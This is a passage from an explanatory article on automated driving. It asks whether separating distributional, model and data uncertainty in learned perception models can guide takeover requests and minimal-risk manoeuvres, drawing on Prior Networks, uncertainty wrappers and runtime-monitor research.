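# Distributional and model uncertainty in automated driving: can telling them apart guide handover and minimal-risk manoeuvres?

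## Handing over, stopping, and the kinds of uncertainty involved

An automated driving system is the hardware and software that steers, brakes, accelerates and monitors the road in place of a human driver. Manufacturers build these systems for limited conditions, such as motorways in good weather, and rely heavily on machine learning, in which engineers fit a model to a large set of examples instead of writing its rules by hand. A car with such a system will eventually meet a situation it may not be able to handle. It can then carry on, ask a person to take over, or bring itself to a stop.

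One proposal is to choose between handing over and stopping according to why the system is unsure. The system would respond one way to a scene unlike anything in its training data, and another way to a familiar scene that the model has learned badly. Judging the proposal requires knowing who drives once the system cannot, and how a learned model that is unsure differs from one that is simply wrong.

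### Who drives when the system cannot

SAE International, a professional body for vehicle engineers, maintains a scale of driving automation from Level 0 (none) to Level 5 (everywhere a human could drive). The current edition of its *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2026) gives a short description of each level. At Level 3, human driving is "needed following an alert or evident vehicle malfunction", and at Level 4 it is "not needed to mitigate risk". The committee warns that these phrases are not the definitions. It set out who does what at much greater length in the previous edition (2021).

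At Level 3, or conditional automation, the system does all the driving within its operational design domain (ODD), meaning the roads, weather, speeds and other conditions it was designed for. The person in the driver's seat does not have to watch the road but must be ready to take over. At Level 4 the system also performs the fallback, the response needed when normal driving cannot continue, and everyone on board is a passenger.

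The edge of an ODD is not as exact as its definition. SAE International gives the example of a Level 3 motorway feature that requires visible lane lines. The car can handle a short stretch of faded paint by using a digital map or following the vehicle in front. It asks the driver to take over only if the lines stay hidden for longer.

That call is a takeover request (SAE's term is "request to intervene", and the term in UN rules is "transition demand"). It has two parts, an alert to the person and a period in which the car keeps driving. If a radar fails, for instance, a Level 3 car issues the alert, slows down and keeps driving for several seconds while the person gets ready. The person then resumes driving, or stops the car safely if it is no longer fit to drive.

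What the person does before the alert matters just as much. SAE asks the person to be receptive, which it distinguishes from monitoring, just as someone can hear a telephone ring without listening for it. A receptive person will also notice a burst tyre without an alert, because the car pulls to one side. A misread speed limit gives no such physical cue. If the system fails to detect its mistake, no alert sounds, and nobody has a duty to be watching.

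A minimal-risk manoeuvre is the automated alternative to handing control to the human driver. It ends in what SAE calls a minimal risk condition, a stable, stopped state that lowers the risk of a crash when the trip cannot or should not continue. The car may brake to a halt in its lane or leave the traffic and park on the shoulder, which are very different places to stop. "Minimal" means the least risk available at that moment, which may still be considerable. The responsible UN forum adopted rules on automated driving on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). The rules use a different term for the same idea, and GlobalAutoRegs (2026) lists the drafting change from "minimal risk manoeuvre" to "fallback to a mitigated risk condition".

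A Level 4 system must always be able to reach such a state by itself. It may invite a passenger to drive, but it cannot depend on the passenger accepting. A Level 3 system may be able to stop safely in some parts of its ODD, such as where the shoulder is clear, but not in others. If the person ignores the request to take over, the vehicle may have a last-resort function that stops it in its path. SAE classes this function as separate from the automated driving system.

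Level 3 cars are scarce. S&P Global's *Why level 2+ is outpacing level 3 autonomous driving* (2026) reported in April that BMW was dropping its system from the revised 7 Series and that Mercedes-Benz was likely to do the same with the S-Class and EQS. The reasons included a price of €6,000 to €7,000 and a system that regularly switched itself off, handing control back to the driver. Manufacturers from China to North America still plan such systems.

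### One scene, from camera to brake

*Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025), a University of York review, divides the work of an autonomous system into sensing, understanding, deciding and acting. For example, a Level 3 car on a motorway at dusk might approach roadworks where a temporary sign lowers the limit to 60 km/h and a worker is standing beside a parked van.

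The camera records light and the radar records echoes. Perception models use these to identify things such as a sign reading 60, a van, a person and the edges of the lane. Prediction estimates where each will be over the next few seconds. Planning picks a path and a speed, and simple controllers turn the plan into steering and braking.

Each learned component can fail differently. The perception system may misread a speed limit of 60 as 80, or detect the worker and the van as one object. Even if perception detects the worker correctly, the prediction model may get their next movement wrong because it was trained mostly on people on city pavements, who rarely step backwards into a traffic lane. A learned planner may choose a speed that suits an open motorway.

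Errors in one stage also affect later stages. The prediction model forecasts the movement of only the objects on the list, so if perception has left the worker off, no forecast includes a person, and the forecast for the parked van may still be highly confident. Low uncertainty in a later stage therefore does not show that the earlier stages were correct.

### Unsure in different ways, and wrong without being unsure

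Data uncertainty, which many authors call aleatoric, comes from ambiguity or noise in the input itself. If mud covers the first digit of a speed-limit sign, the limit could be 60 or 80, and more training images would not settle which it is.

Model uncertainty is uncertainty about the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. If the training data contained only a handful of temporary signs, many settings of those numbers would fit the data equally well but give different predictions for the next sign. More examples would rule out some of these settings.

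Distributional uncertainty arises when the input differs from the model's training data. For example, the car may have a clear view of a sign whose design appears nowhere in its training images. Researchers call an input out-of-distribution (OOD) if it does not come from the distribution behind the training data.

Usage varies, and many authors use "epistemic uncertainty" for both model and distributional uncertainty. In *Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, an early treatment of the subject for automated driving, Shafaei, Kugele, Osman and Knoll (2018) defined epistemic uncertainty as model-dependent and in the same sentence described it as a measure of familiarity. Familiarity depends on how the input relates to the training data, so it concerns distributional uncertainty. They then listed distributional shift as a separate cause for concern. Engineers need separate names for the two kinds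 if they are to trigger different responses.

A model flaw is a systematic error on inputs that the training data covered. A made-up example shows how it differs from uncertainty. Suppose engineers train an ensemble of five networks on the same images, each from a different random starting point, and treat the networks' disagreement as a measure of uncertainty. The temporary sign reads 60.

- If the sign is muddy, each network may give about 50% to 60 and 50% to 80. They agree that the picture does not settle the matter, which is data uncertainty.
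- If temporary signs were scarce in training, three networks may put 95% on 60 while two put 95% on 80. Each is sure and they contradict one another, which indicates model uncertainty.
- If somebody had labelled a batch of temporary 60 signs as 80, all five may put 98% on 80. They are confident, unanimous and wrong.

In the last case, the ensemble shows no uncertainty because its networks learned the same mistake from the same data in the same way. Its output looks just as it would for a sign that really did read 80, so a response triggered by high model uncertainty will never start. This is easy to overlook because people use "the model is uncertain" and "the model is unreliable" interchangeably in everyday speech.

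In *System Theoretic View on Uncertainties*, Gansch and Adee, of the engineering firm Bosch, add a third kind of uncertainty to the aleatory and epistemic kinds. They call it "ontological" uncertainty, meaning complete ignorance of something that matters. In their example, observers know of two planets in a universe. Repeated observation makes the estimated positions of both more exact, which reduces the epistemic uncertainty. Then a third planet, which the model leaves out, pulls the others off course. As a rule of thumb, they say, epistemic uncertainty concerns a model's accuracy and ontological uncertainty its correctness, though they concede that the boundary is blurred.

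Gansch and Adee's ontological uncertainty differs slightly from a model flaw, since nobody had ever observed the third planet, whereas the mislabelled signs were in the training set all along. The practical consequence is much the same. They doubt that components which estimate their own uncertainty can cope with the ontological kind, and they put more trust in monitoring the system in the field after release and correcting it.

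### A map with three regions

Hodge and colleagues classify these failures by where the input falls. The ODD is a subset of everything a car could meet, and the trained model covers only part of the ODD, with gaps within that part.

The first region is everything outside the ODD, such as a Chinese traffic sign when the system was developed for the European market. The second region is inside the ODD but not adequately covered by the training data, such as a rare sign that appears in so few images that the model may not learn it. The third region is the holes. For example, developers tune the training settings to get the best overall score, and the resulting model happens not to have learned one particular sign.

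The third case is easy to miss. If a sign accounts for one training image in a thousand, a model that gets it wrong every time can still score 99.9%.

The regions also call for different checks. A satellite position is enough to establish that a European car is in China, without any estimate of uncertainty, but it doesn't help with a rare European sign on a European road. Even a perfect measure of how familiar the input looks would give false reassurance about the lost sign.

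The map is useful, but its regions do not correspond exactly to the kinds of uncertainty. The second region covers both the rare sign, which strictly produces model uncertainty because it occurs a few times in the training data, and a sign missing from the data, which would produce distributional uncertainty. The border of the third region also shifts, because Hodge and colleagues first attribute the holes to insufficient or erroneous learning, and later in the review to insufficient or erroneous data as well.

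They also apply "out-of-distribution" (OOD) to all three regions, which stretches the term to cover model flaws. The terms are clearer if OOD refers only to unfamiliar inputs and "out-of-model-scope" refers to any input, familiar or not, on which a particular model gives a wrong output. The lost sign is then out-of-model-scope but not OOD, while an unfamiliar sign that the model happens to read correctly is OOD but not out-of-model-scope.

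### Scoring a monitor

A runtime monitor watches the system in operation and flags outputs or conditions that should not be trusted. Its errors are either missed failures, where it lets a wrong output through, or false alarms, where it flags a correct one.

Suppose a car misreads 20 of 1,000 signs. The monitor gives each reading a suspicion score and flags the 50 that score above some threshold. Of those 50, 15 are errors, so the monitor misses 5 errors and raises 35 false alarms. A lower threshold would catch more errors but raise more false alarms.

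Researchers often summarise this trade-off with one number, the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It is the probability that the monitor gives a random positive case a higher score than a random negative one. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

The meaning of the number depends on what counts as "positive". A monitor may score close to 1 at separating foreign signs from domestic ones but close to 0.5 at separating misread signs from correctly read ones, and only the second score describes missed failures.

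A car also has to run at one threshold, while AUROC averages over all of them. Hodge and colleagues recommend stating a requirement as a maximum false-positive rate at a given true-positive rate. Even a low false-positive rate can be too high. A monitor that checks ten images a second and wrongly flags one in a thousand will raise a false alarm every 100 seconds on average, and no driver would put up with takeover requests that often. In a Level 4 car, the same alarms could cause needless stops in traffic.

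### The question and three answers

In early proposals, the monitor did not choose the response. Shafaei and colleagues sent every anomalous input to a single fail-safe mode and assumed that engineers had already decided whether that mode would slow the car, halt it or hand control to the driver. Hodge and colleagues suggest that a system may need to treat a blurred road sign differently from a sign it has never seen. The question is whether a moving car can tell distributional from model uncertainty reliably and early enough to choose better between carrying on, handing over and stopping.

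One view is that telling distributional and model uncertainty apart can guide handover and minimal-risk manoeuvres, so the car should estimate each separately and match its response to the source. A second view is that the cause doesn't matter, and the monitor should predict how likely the output is to be wrong for any reason, including flaws in the model. A third view is that the car should give little weight to a model's estimates of its own reliability and rely on operating limits it can check and a stop it can always carry out.

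## The view that the source of uncertainty should choose the response

The clearest statement of this view comes from general machine-learning research. In *Predictive Uncertainty Estimation via Prior Networks*, Malinin and Gales (2018) argued that a system should estimate data, model and distributional uncertainty separately because different sources call for different actions. Their one example was that if a system detects distributional uncertainty, its developers know to collect more training data of that kind. They listed autonomous vehicles among the uses where errors have serious consequences, but did not say how a car should respond to each source of uncertainty.

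### One reading, several remedies

Suppose a car approaches a temporary speed-limit sign and assigns a 50% probability to a limit of 60 km/h and 50% to 80 km/h. If it had to choose a speed immediately, the source of its uncertainty would not matter. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2019) accepts this point, which Bayesian statisticians often make, but adds that an agent can often refuse or delay a decision.

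A moving car is frequently in that position. It may have a few seconds before it reaches the sign, and it may also have a second camera, a map and a person in the driver's seat. These offer different information, so the best one to use depends on what the car lacks. Applied to driving, Malinin and Gales's argument gives the following pairings:

- If the sign is unlike anything in the training data, the model has no basis for reading it. The car should get out of the situation, by handing over to a driver who may understand the sign or by starting a minimal-risk manoeuvre.
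- If the sign is of a known type that rarely appeared in training, another channel may have the answer, such as a map or a network trained on different data. The car should consult it, keep larger safety margins in the meantime, and save the images so that developers can retrain the model.
- If mud hides a digit, the next picture might show it. The car should slow down and look again.

The argument for matching the response to the source of uncertainty is that a mismatched response would often achieve nothing. Retraining does not help the model read a muddy sign, and more sharp pictures do not help it interpret a sign it does not know. A takeover request over an illegible digit disturbs the driver for no benefit if the digit becomes legible half a second later.

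Looking again can reduce data uncertainty, even though it is usually described as irreducible, because that description applies only to a single input. More training cannot recover a digit that a picture does not contain, but a picture taken from ten metres closer is a new input and may show the digit.

In *Timeseries-aware Uncertainty Wrappers for Uncertainty Quantification of Information-Fusion-Enhanced AI Models*, Groß, Kläs and colleagues (2023) tested how much seeing a traffic sign repeatedly helps a model classify it. They used 1,307 series of German traffic-sign images, each showing one sign as a car approached, and added realistic defects such as rain, darkness and motion blur. Combining the model's successive classifications made the final one more accurate.

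The certainty of the combined answer is harder to estimate. If each of three readings has a 10% chance of being wrong, the chance that all three are wrong is 0.1% only if their errors are independent. Mud that hides a digit in one picture usually hides it in the next. In the study's images, most defects stayed the same throughout a series, and only motion blur and artificial backlight could vary. Groß and colleagues therefore estimated the uncertainty from features of the whole series, including how many readings agreed with the combined answer and how many different answers had appeared. Looking again is a good response to ambiguous data only when something about the view is likely to change.

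### Adding a layer to the prediction

To choose among these responses, a car needs a separate number for each source. Malinin and Gales start from the standard Bayesian account of a prediction. Let x be the image, y the sign's class, D the training data and θ the network's parameters. Then:

P(y | x, D) = ∫ P(y | x, θ) p(θ | D) dθ

p(θ | D) is the probability of each parameter setting given the training data. The integral averages the predictions of all the settings, weighted by their probability. The class probabilities from one setting, P(y | x, θ), represent data uncertainty, and the spread of p(θ | D) represents model uncertainty.

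This formula has no separate term for an unfamiliar image. Bayesian methods rely on the plausible parameter settings giving different predictions when an image is far from the training data, so distributional uncertainty shows up as part of model uncertainty. Malinin and Gales object that it is hard to guarantee that the predictions will differ on the right images when a model has tens of millions of parameters.

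Their solution is to change what the network outputs. An ordinary classifier outputs one list of class probabilities, such as 0.5 for 60, 0.5 for 80 and 0 for 100. Call such a list μ. A Prior Network outputs a distribution over all the possible lists, p(μ | x, θ). Averaging over that distribution gives the class probabilities for one parameter setting:

P(y | x, θ) = ∫ P(y | μ) p(μ | x, θ) dμ

Substituting this into the first formula produces the three-layer version:

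P(y | x, D) = ∫∫ P(y | μ) p(μ | x, θ) p(θ | D) dμ dθ

The factor P(y | μ) now represents data uncertainty, p(μ | x, θ) distributional uncertainty and p(θ | D) model uncertainty. The final class probabilities can be unchanged, but engineers can now see how strongly the network favoured one list of probabilities over the others before averaging.

The layers still affect one another. If the training data leave θ poorly determined, p(μ | x, θ) varies from one setting of θ to the next, which in turn affects the estimate of data uncertainty. Malinin and Gales acknowledge this and describe the model as a hierarchy.

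### The Dirichlet distribution and its precision

A Prior Network needs some mathematical form for its distribution over lists, and Malinin and Gales chose the Dirichlet distribution. For three classes it has three positive parameters, α₁, α₂ and α₃, and its density at a list μ is proportional to:

μ₁^(α₁−1) · μ₂^(α₂−1) · μ₃^(α₃−1)

When all three parameters equal 1, every exponent is zero and all lists are equally likely, so the Dirichlet is flat. The average list gives class c the probability α_c/α₀, where α₀ is the precision, the sum of the parameters. A higher precision concentrates the distribution more tightly around its average.

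Precision can be understood as an amount of evidence. Ulmer, Hardmeier and Frellsen (2021), in *Prior and Posterior Networks*, a survey of these methods, explain that Bayes' rule updates a Dirichlet by adding the number of observations of each class to that class's parameter. If the parameters start at (1, 1, 1), 99 observations of each class change them to (100, 100, 100), while 99 observations of only the first class change them to (100, 1, 1). The analogy is limited because a Prior Network computes its parameters from the image, and nothing forces them to match any real count.

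Ordinary training does not determine the precision, because the usual training objective depends only on the average list of probabilities, and multiplying every α by ten leaves that average unchanged. So when an ordinary classifier assigns a probability of one third to each of three signs, the image could be either ambiguous or unfamiliar.

### Measuring the parts

The usual measure of total uncertainty is entropy, which for a list of probabilities P is:

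H = −Σ P(c) ln P(c)

Entropy calculated with natural logarithms is measured in nats. It is 0 when one class has probability 1. With three classes, its maximum is ln 3, or about 1.099 nats, when all are equally likely.

Malinin and Gales then calculate the average entropy of the individual lists, which is the expected data uncertainty. Subtracting it from the total leaves the mutual information between the class and the list:

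I[y; μ] = H(average list) − average of H(list)

Mutual information measures how much someone would learn about the right class probabilities from being told the true class. It is close to 0 when the network has little uncertainty about those probabilities, even if they are equal for every class.

Two invented outputs show how the formula behaves (author's arithmetic, not experimental results). Suppose the possible signs are 60, 80 and 100. For a flat Dirichlet, (1, 1, 1), the total is 1.099 and the average entropy of a list is 1/2 + 1/3, or 0.833, so the mutual information is 0.265. For a sharp one, (100, 100, 100), the total is also 1.099, but the average entropy is 1.095, so the mutual information is 0.003. Both outputs give each sign a probability of one third, but the flat one suggests an unfamiliar kind of sign, while the sharp one suggests a familiar sign that is illegible.

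A single Prior Network cannot also provide model uncertainty, because it has only one setting of θ. Malinin and Gales made this simplification in their own experiments. An ensemble of Prior Networks would restore the missing layer. The chain rule of information theory then splits the mutual information:

I[y; μ] = I[y; θ] + I[y; μ | θ]

I[y; θ] measures model uncertainty as disagreement between the members' average lists. I[y; μ | θ] measures distributional uncertainty as the average spread within each member. The split works because the parameters affect the predicted class only through μ. With an ensemble, I[y; μ], which Malinin and Gales label distributional uncertainty, therefore includes model uncertainty.

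The table applies the split to ensembles of two equally weighted members (author's arithmetic, in nats; rounding accounts for small gaps in the sums).

| Outputs of the two members | Total | Model | Distributional | Data |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Both (100, 100, 100) | 1.099 | 0 | 0.003 | 1.095 |
| Both (1, 1, 1) | 1.099 | 0 | 0.265 | 0.833 |
| (100, 1, 1) and (1, 100, 1) | 0.741 | 0.631 | 0.008 | 0.102 |
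| Both (100, 1, 1), sign reads 60 | 0.110 | 0 | 0.008 | 0.102 |
| Both (100, 1, 1), sign reads 80 | 0.110 | 0 | 0.008 | 0.102 |

In the first three rows, an illegible sign, an unfamiliar sign and a disagreement between confident networks produce clearly different patterns, as the proposal requires, and each pattern could trigger a different response.

In the flat case, however, the largest component is data uncertainty, at 0.833, even though there may be nothing wrong with the picture. Most of the probability lists in a flat Dirichlet spread their probability across several classes, which raises the average entropy. A car that responded to the largest component would therefore slow down and look again at a sign it had no means of reading. To avoid this, it would need a separate threshold for each component, which engineers would have to set from data.

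The last two rows are more troubling because a shared mistake produces the same numbers as a correct reading, as with the mislabelled signs described earlier. Ulmer and colleagues make the related point that these methods cannot reveal the uncertainty that comes from choosing the wrong type of model, even when they are applied to the best model of that type. Splitting the uncertainty more finely does not help, because the ensemble shows almost none, so some other check must catch a shared flaw.

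### Teaching a network to be unsure

The tidy Dirichlets in the table do not arise on their own. Malinin and Gales train a Prior Network on two sets of images at once and minimise the sum of two terms:

loss = average over familiar images of KL(sharp target ‖ output) + average over OOD images of KL(flat target ‖ output)

KL, or Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one distribution is from another and is zero when they match. The target is a sharp Dirichlet centred close to the correct class for a familiar image, and the flat Dirichlet for an OOD image. The developer chooses the precision of the sharp target, which controls how sharp it is. Malinin and Gales set it to 1,000 for handwritten digits and to 100 for small photographs of ten kinds of object.

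The developer must also choose the OOD images. This is the hardest part to apply to driving, because nobody has a sample of everything a car might fail to recognise. For the digits, Malinin and Gales generated artificial images near the edge of the familiar region. For the CIFAR-10 photographs, they used CIFAR-100, a related collection that shows other kinds of object. A developer of a sign reader might use foreign signs and advertising boards, and the network would learn to give flat outputs for those. It is unclear how the network would respond to a type of sign that nobody thought to include.

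After training with CIFAR-100 as the unfamiliar set, the Prior Network separated CIFAR-10 from TinyImageNet with an AUROC of 0.946, compared with 0.887 for the entropy of an ordinary network. It could therefore spot unfamiliar images from a collection it had not been trained on, though these were also small photographs of objects.

A second test addressed the separation itself. Malinin and Gales trained networks on handwritten digits, used characters from other alphabets as unfamiliar inputs, and then added enough noise to make the digits ambiguous. On clean images, the ordinary network's entropy separated the digits from the unfamiliar characters with an AUROC of 0.988. With noise, the AUROC fell to 0.584, not far above chance. A noisy digit and an unfamiliar character both produce high entropy, and the proposal aims to remove this confusion.

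The Prior Network kept an AUROC of 0.998 with differential entropy, a different measure from the one in the table. Differential entropy directly measures how spread out the Dirichlet is. On the same noisy images, the network's mutual information scored only 0.223, well below chance, meaning that noisy digits generally received higher scores than unfamiliar characters. Because these two measures of "distributional uncertainty" from the same network gave opposite rankings, a car that relied on one of them would need evidence for that particular measure. The result also comes from small greyscale images of single characters, which are very different from traffic scenes, and independent tests are needed to establish whether such separation holds more generally.

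Malinin and Gales also compared how well the measures detected wrong answers on familiar images. The probability of the top class worked best and differential entropy worst, scoring 0.990 and 0.929 on the digits, so a measure that detects unfamiliar images well is not necessarily the best at detecting mistakes.

### Other ways to estimate the same quantities

Ensembles of ordinary networks are the most direct alternative. The entropy of the average list gives the total uncertainty, the average entropy of the members' lists gives the data uncertainty, and the difference is the members' disagreement. Ordinary networks have no distribution over lists, so a rare sign and an unknown sign would both show up as disagreement. Ensembles also need a lot of computation, because every image has to pass through every network.

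Monte Carlo dropout approximates an ensemble with one network. Dropout switches off randomly chosen units, usually only during training. Monte Carlo dropout also switches them off during operation, and the system runs each image through the network many times. The system then calculates the same quantities from the spread of the answers as it would from the disagreement within an ensemble. Training takes less computation than training an ensemble, but the repeated runs take time, which is limited in a moving car.

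Prior Networks are a type of evidential network, which Ulmer and colleagues define as a network that can fall back on a uniform distribution for unknown inputs. Most evidential networks produce all their estimates in one run. The survey compares an ensemble of 50 networks, 50 runs of a dropout network, and one Prior Network on measurements of three iris species. For a flower roughly equidistant from all three groups and far from any training example, the ensemble and dropout still gave two of the species higher probability. The Prior Network's output was almost flat, which is the better answer when there is no evidence. This single example illustrates the idea but cannot show which method is more reliable.

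Several evidential methods do not need OOD images. Some add a training penalty for evidence assigned to the wrong classes, in the hope that unfamiliar inputs will then receive little evidence for any class. Others use distillation, which trains a single Prior Network to reproduce the spread of an ensemble's predictions. Distillation makes the final system faster, but the network inherits any blind spot that the ensemble's members share.

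Another problem is that, in the original scheme, a poorly determined model and an unfamiliar input both produce a spread-out Dirichlet, differing only in degree. The survey reports that Nandy and colleagues later thought the two could be confused. They instead train the network to push the density for unfamiliar inputs out to the edges of the space of lists, leaving an even spread to indicate model uncertainty. This matters for the proposal because a car cannot match its response to the source if two sources look alike.

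Feature-distance methods compare each new image with the training images. Before a network picks a class, it turns the image into a set of numbers called features. The developer records the features of the training images, and the car then measures how far the new image's features are from them or how densely they cluster around it. A large distance or low density suggests distributional uncertainty. These methods need no chosen OOD images, but they depend on features that the network learned for another purpose. If the network never learned to represent the detail that makes a sign new, the sign may land among familiar ones. A mislabelled but common sign will lie in the middle of its group and appear entirely safe.

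A car also has to predict continuous numbers, such as the distance to a parked van. *Regression Prior Networks* (Malinin, Chervontsev and colleagues, 2020) adapts the method to such outputs. An ordinary regression network might output a bell curve centred on 40 m, while the adapted version outputs a distribution over bell curves. If the image is noisy but familiar, the plausible curves should all be wide and have nearly the same centre. If the image is unfamiliar, both their centres and their widths should vary. The adapted version was competitive with ensembles on tasks that included estimating depth from a single camera on KITTI, a driving dataset.

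In that paper Malinin and colleagues divided total uncertainty into only two parts, data uncertainty and "knowledge" uncertainty, which covers whatever the model does not know about the input. They also conceded that choosing out-of-distribution (OOD) data can be particularly difficult in some applications. Two years after the argument for three separate sources, the method closest to driving used only two. A car using it could assess whether another look might help, but not whether the scene was unfamiliar or the model poorly determined.

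### The engineering version: fit, quality and scope

Researchers at the Fraunhofer Institute for Experimental Software Engineering (IESE) in Germany reached a similar division in a different way, by asking which causes of error an engineer could check with existing tools. Kläs (2018), in *Towards Identifying and Managing Sources of Uncertainty in AI and Machine Learning*, describes three layers nested like those of an onion.

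The core is model fit, the errors a model makes even on good data from the setting it was built for. Developers measure it by testing the model on labelled examples it did not see in training. The middle layer is input quality, the extra uncertainty from poor conditions such as low light or a badly focused image. The outer layer is scope compliance, the likelihood that the model is working within its intended setting.

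Kläs defines scope precisely, for example as all valid traffic signs in Germany as seen from passenger cars in 2016. A model tested on German signs is out of scope on American roads, whatever its test results. It can also fall out of scope within Germany, which introduced, changed or withdrew more than 40 traffic signs in 2017 alone.

The layers only roughly match the three sources in the formula. Scope compliance is close to distributional uncertainty, but it also covers where and when a car is driving, not just how an image looks. Input quality covers much of what makes data ambiguous, though it is disputed where sensor faults belong. Model fit includes model uncertainty, but also model flaws and the noise that remains in clean data, because a test counts wrong answers regardless of their cause.

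That breadth helps with the shared flaw in the table. If two networks both read 80 as 60 on a batch of speed-limit signs, their agreement hides the errors, but testing against correct labels will reveal them and raise the measured error rate. Testing will miss them if whoever mislabelled the training images made the same mistake in the test set. A flaw confined to one rare sign will also barely change the average error rate.

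To help manage safety during development, Czarnecki and Salay (2019), in *Towards a Framework to Manage Perceptual Uncertainty for Safe Automated Driving*, proposed using perceptual uncertainty as a performance measure in safety requirements and set out factors that influence it. Knowing the source of uncertainty has fairly clear value for a developer, because poor fit calls for a better model, poor input for a better camera or more examples in bad light, and a scope problem for a tighter limit on use. It is harder to show that a car can use the same distinctions in the seconds before it must act.

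### How the uncertainty wrapper works

The IESE group used the onion model to build the uncertainty wrapper, a component that estimates the uncertainty of each output as a car drives. *Uncertainty Wrappers for Data-Driven Models* (2019) introduced the wrapper, which treats the underlying model as a black box and uses any information that helps to predict an error, including information the model never receives.

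Kläs had already explained why an outside component might estimate a model's uncertainty better than the model itself. Knowing that an image has low resolution does not help to determine whether a sign reads 60 or 80, so training tends to discard that information, even though it is very useful for deciding how far to trust the answer.

In the wrapper described in *A Study on Mitigating Hard Boundaries of Decision-Tree-based Uncertainty Estimates* (Gerber, Jöckel and Kläs, 2022), a scope model collects facts such as the car's GPS position. A scope compliance model compares these facts with the intended limits to estimate the probability that the car is outside those limits. Where developers cannot list the limits in advance, the wrapper can instead measure how similar the current data are to the development data.

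A quality model records conditions that may affect the input. To detect rain, for example, it might use a rain sensor or a separate network trained to recognise rain in images. A decision tree, trained on examples where developers know both the conditions and whether the perception model was right, then sorts these conditions into groups with similar error rates, called leaves. It might first split images by darkness, then split the dark ones by distance. Model fit does not need a separate sensor, because each leaf's error rate already includes the mistakes the perception model makes under those conditions.

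The developers next calibrate the leaves on new data that represent the intended scope. They count the errors in each leaf and calculate an upper limit on its error rate at a chosen confidence level, so that a small sample does not make the model look safer than it is. Jöckel, Kläs and colleagues (2023), in *Uncertainty Wrapper in the medical domain*, applied the method to blood-cell classification. They chose a confidence level of 99% and, for one cell type, removed leaves with fewer than 200 examples.

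The confidence level has a large effect. If a leaf contains 200 independent examples and no errors, the strongest claim it can support at 99% confidence is an error rate below 2.3% (author's arithmetic). Supporting a claim of less than 1% would require 459 examples without an error. Images from the same drive are rarely independent, so the real requirement would be higher. Every extra split in the tree divides the examples among more leaves and makes such claims harder to support.

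Finally, the wrapper combines the scope estimate with the figure from the leaf. In a simplified, made-up case, a car near a national border has a 5% chance of being out of scope, and the leaf gives a 2.3% chance of error within scope. If the wrapper counts every out-of-scope reading as wrong, the reading is correct with probability 0.95 × 0.977, or about 0.928, so the combined uncertainty is about 7.2%.

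An engineer can read the tree and see which conditions led to an estimate, but its sharp boundaries are a weakness. Gerber and colleagues give the example of a pedestrian whose distance changes from 14.9 m to 15.1 m, which could move the image into another leaf with a very different uncertainty. If a takeover request depended on the uncertainty estimate, a change of a few centimetres could determine whether it sounded. The team tried five smoother alternatives on simulated scenes with pedestrians. Random forests, which average many trees, looked the most promising overall, but all five were harder to interpret and slower to run.

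### From several sources to one number

The wrapper separates the sources of uncertainty to estimate the chance of error, then combines them into one number. A reading with 7.2% uncertainty could come from a clear picture near a border or a dark picture well inside the country. A planner that receives only the combined number cannot treat the two differently.

The group's work on responses takes the same approach. *Architectural patterns for handling runtime uncertainty of data-driven models in safety-critical perception* (Groß, Adler and colleagues, 2022) examines a car that follows another closely and uses a learned model to estimate the grip between the leader's tyres and the road. If that estimate is too low, the follower underestimates how hard the leader can brake and drives too close.

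In one of their designs, a supervisor replaces the estimate with the worst case, the highest grip the leader could have, when the uncertainty exceeds a fixed threshold. Another design receives the uncertainty for every possible grip value and picks a value high enough to meet the threshold. Each design also has a version in which the threshold varies with the situation, so that the car can accept more uncertainty at low speed, where a collision would do less harm. None of the four designs takes the cause of the uncertainty into account. Fraunhofer IESE's *AI model with dependable uncertainty estimates*, which describes work with the engineering firm IAV, likewise presents the wrapper's output as an input to dynamic risk management, which adjusts a system's behaviour to the current risk.

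A supporter of source-based responses can reply that merging the estimates is a design choice. The wrapper already calculates them separately and could pass them to a planner before combining them into one figure. A failed GPS check could then start a handover, while a leaf for dark images could make the car slow down. Similarly, in their medical study, Jöckel and colleagues plotted the uncertainty of individual cells to give experts hints about its cause and help them choose a countermeasure. Those experts could take their time with the plots and use their own knowledge to interpret them. In a car, engineers would have to write the countermeasures in advance and show that choosing among them by source gives better results than acting on the combined figure.

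## The view that only the chance of error matters

If a car acts on one combined uncertainty figure, that figure only has to show how likely the output is to be wrong, not where the uncertainty comes from. In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) argue that a runtime monitor exists to reject wrong outputs, and that an input's resemblance to the training data is only a clue to whether the output is wrong. They were criticising research on detecting out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs, but their argument is also relevant to Malinin and Gales's three-way split.

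Its appeal is easiest to see when a system has only two options. Suppose it can accept an output or reject it, that accepting a wrong output costs M, and that rejecting a correct one costs F. If the output is wrong with probability p, rejecting is the better choice when pM is greater than (1 − p)F, which means when:

p > F / (F + M)

If a missed error is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, the system should reject any output with more than a 1% chance of being wrong, regardless of what would cause the error.

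### Model scope and training domain

Let f be a trained network and Ω(x) the correct answer for an input x. Guérin and colleagues define the model scope as the set of inputs that the network gets right:

D_f = {x : f(x) = Ω(x)}

A perfect monitor accepts everything inside this set and rejects everything outside it. The set is specific to one network, so if developers retrain the network and its weights change, the set and the perfect monitor change too.

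The training domain contains all inputs from the same distribution as the training data. It is the same for every network trained on those data, so researchers can score an out-of-distribution (OOD) detector without checking whether a network's answers were right. They assume that networks perform well inside the training domain and badly outside it.

The assumption that a network misreads unfamiliar inputs and reads familiar ones correctly can fail in two ways. An out-of-distribution (OOD) monitor rejects the reading of an unfamiliar sign even when it is correct, which Guérin and colleagues count as a loss of availability. It also lets through misreadings of familiar signs, which they count as a loss of safety.

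Most of the monitors are the same under either aim. They learn what normal data look like from the training set and reject whatever does not fit. Guérin and colleagues suggest leaving out the training images that the network gets wrong, since those are poor examples of safe inputs. One of their networks misclassified 127 of its 50,000 training images. With such images left out, one simple monitor caught an average of 77% of errors, up from 75%, with almost no change in its false alarms.

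### Where an image becomes unfamiliar

Guérin and colleagues also object that nobody can say exactly where the training domain ends. They made the CIFAR-10 photographs progressively brighter and measured a network's accuracy on them. It was 0.937 on the originals, 0.804 at a brightness factor of 2, 0.552 at 3 and 0.379 at 4. These figures don't show at what brightness a photograph becomes out-of-distribution.

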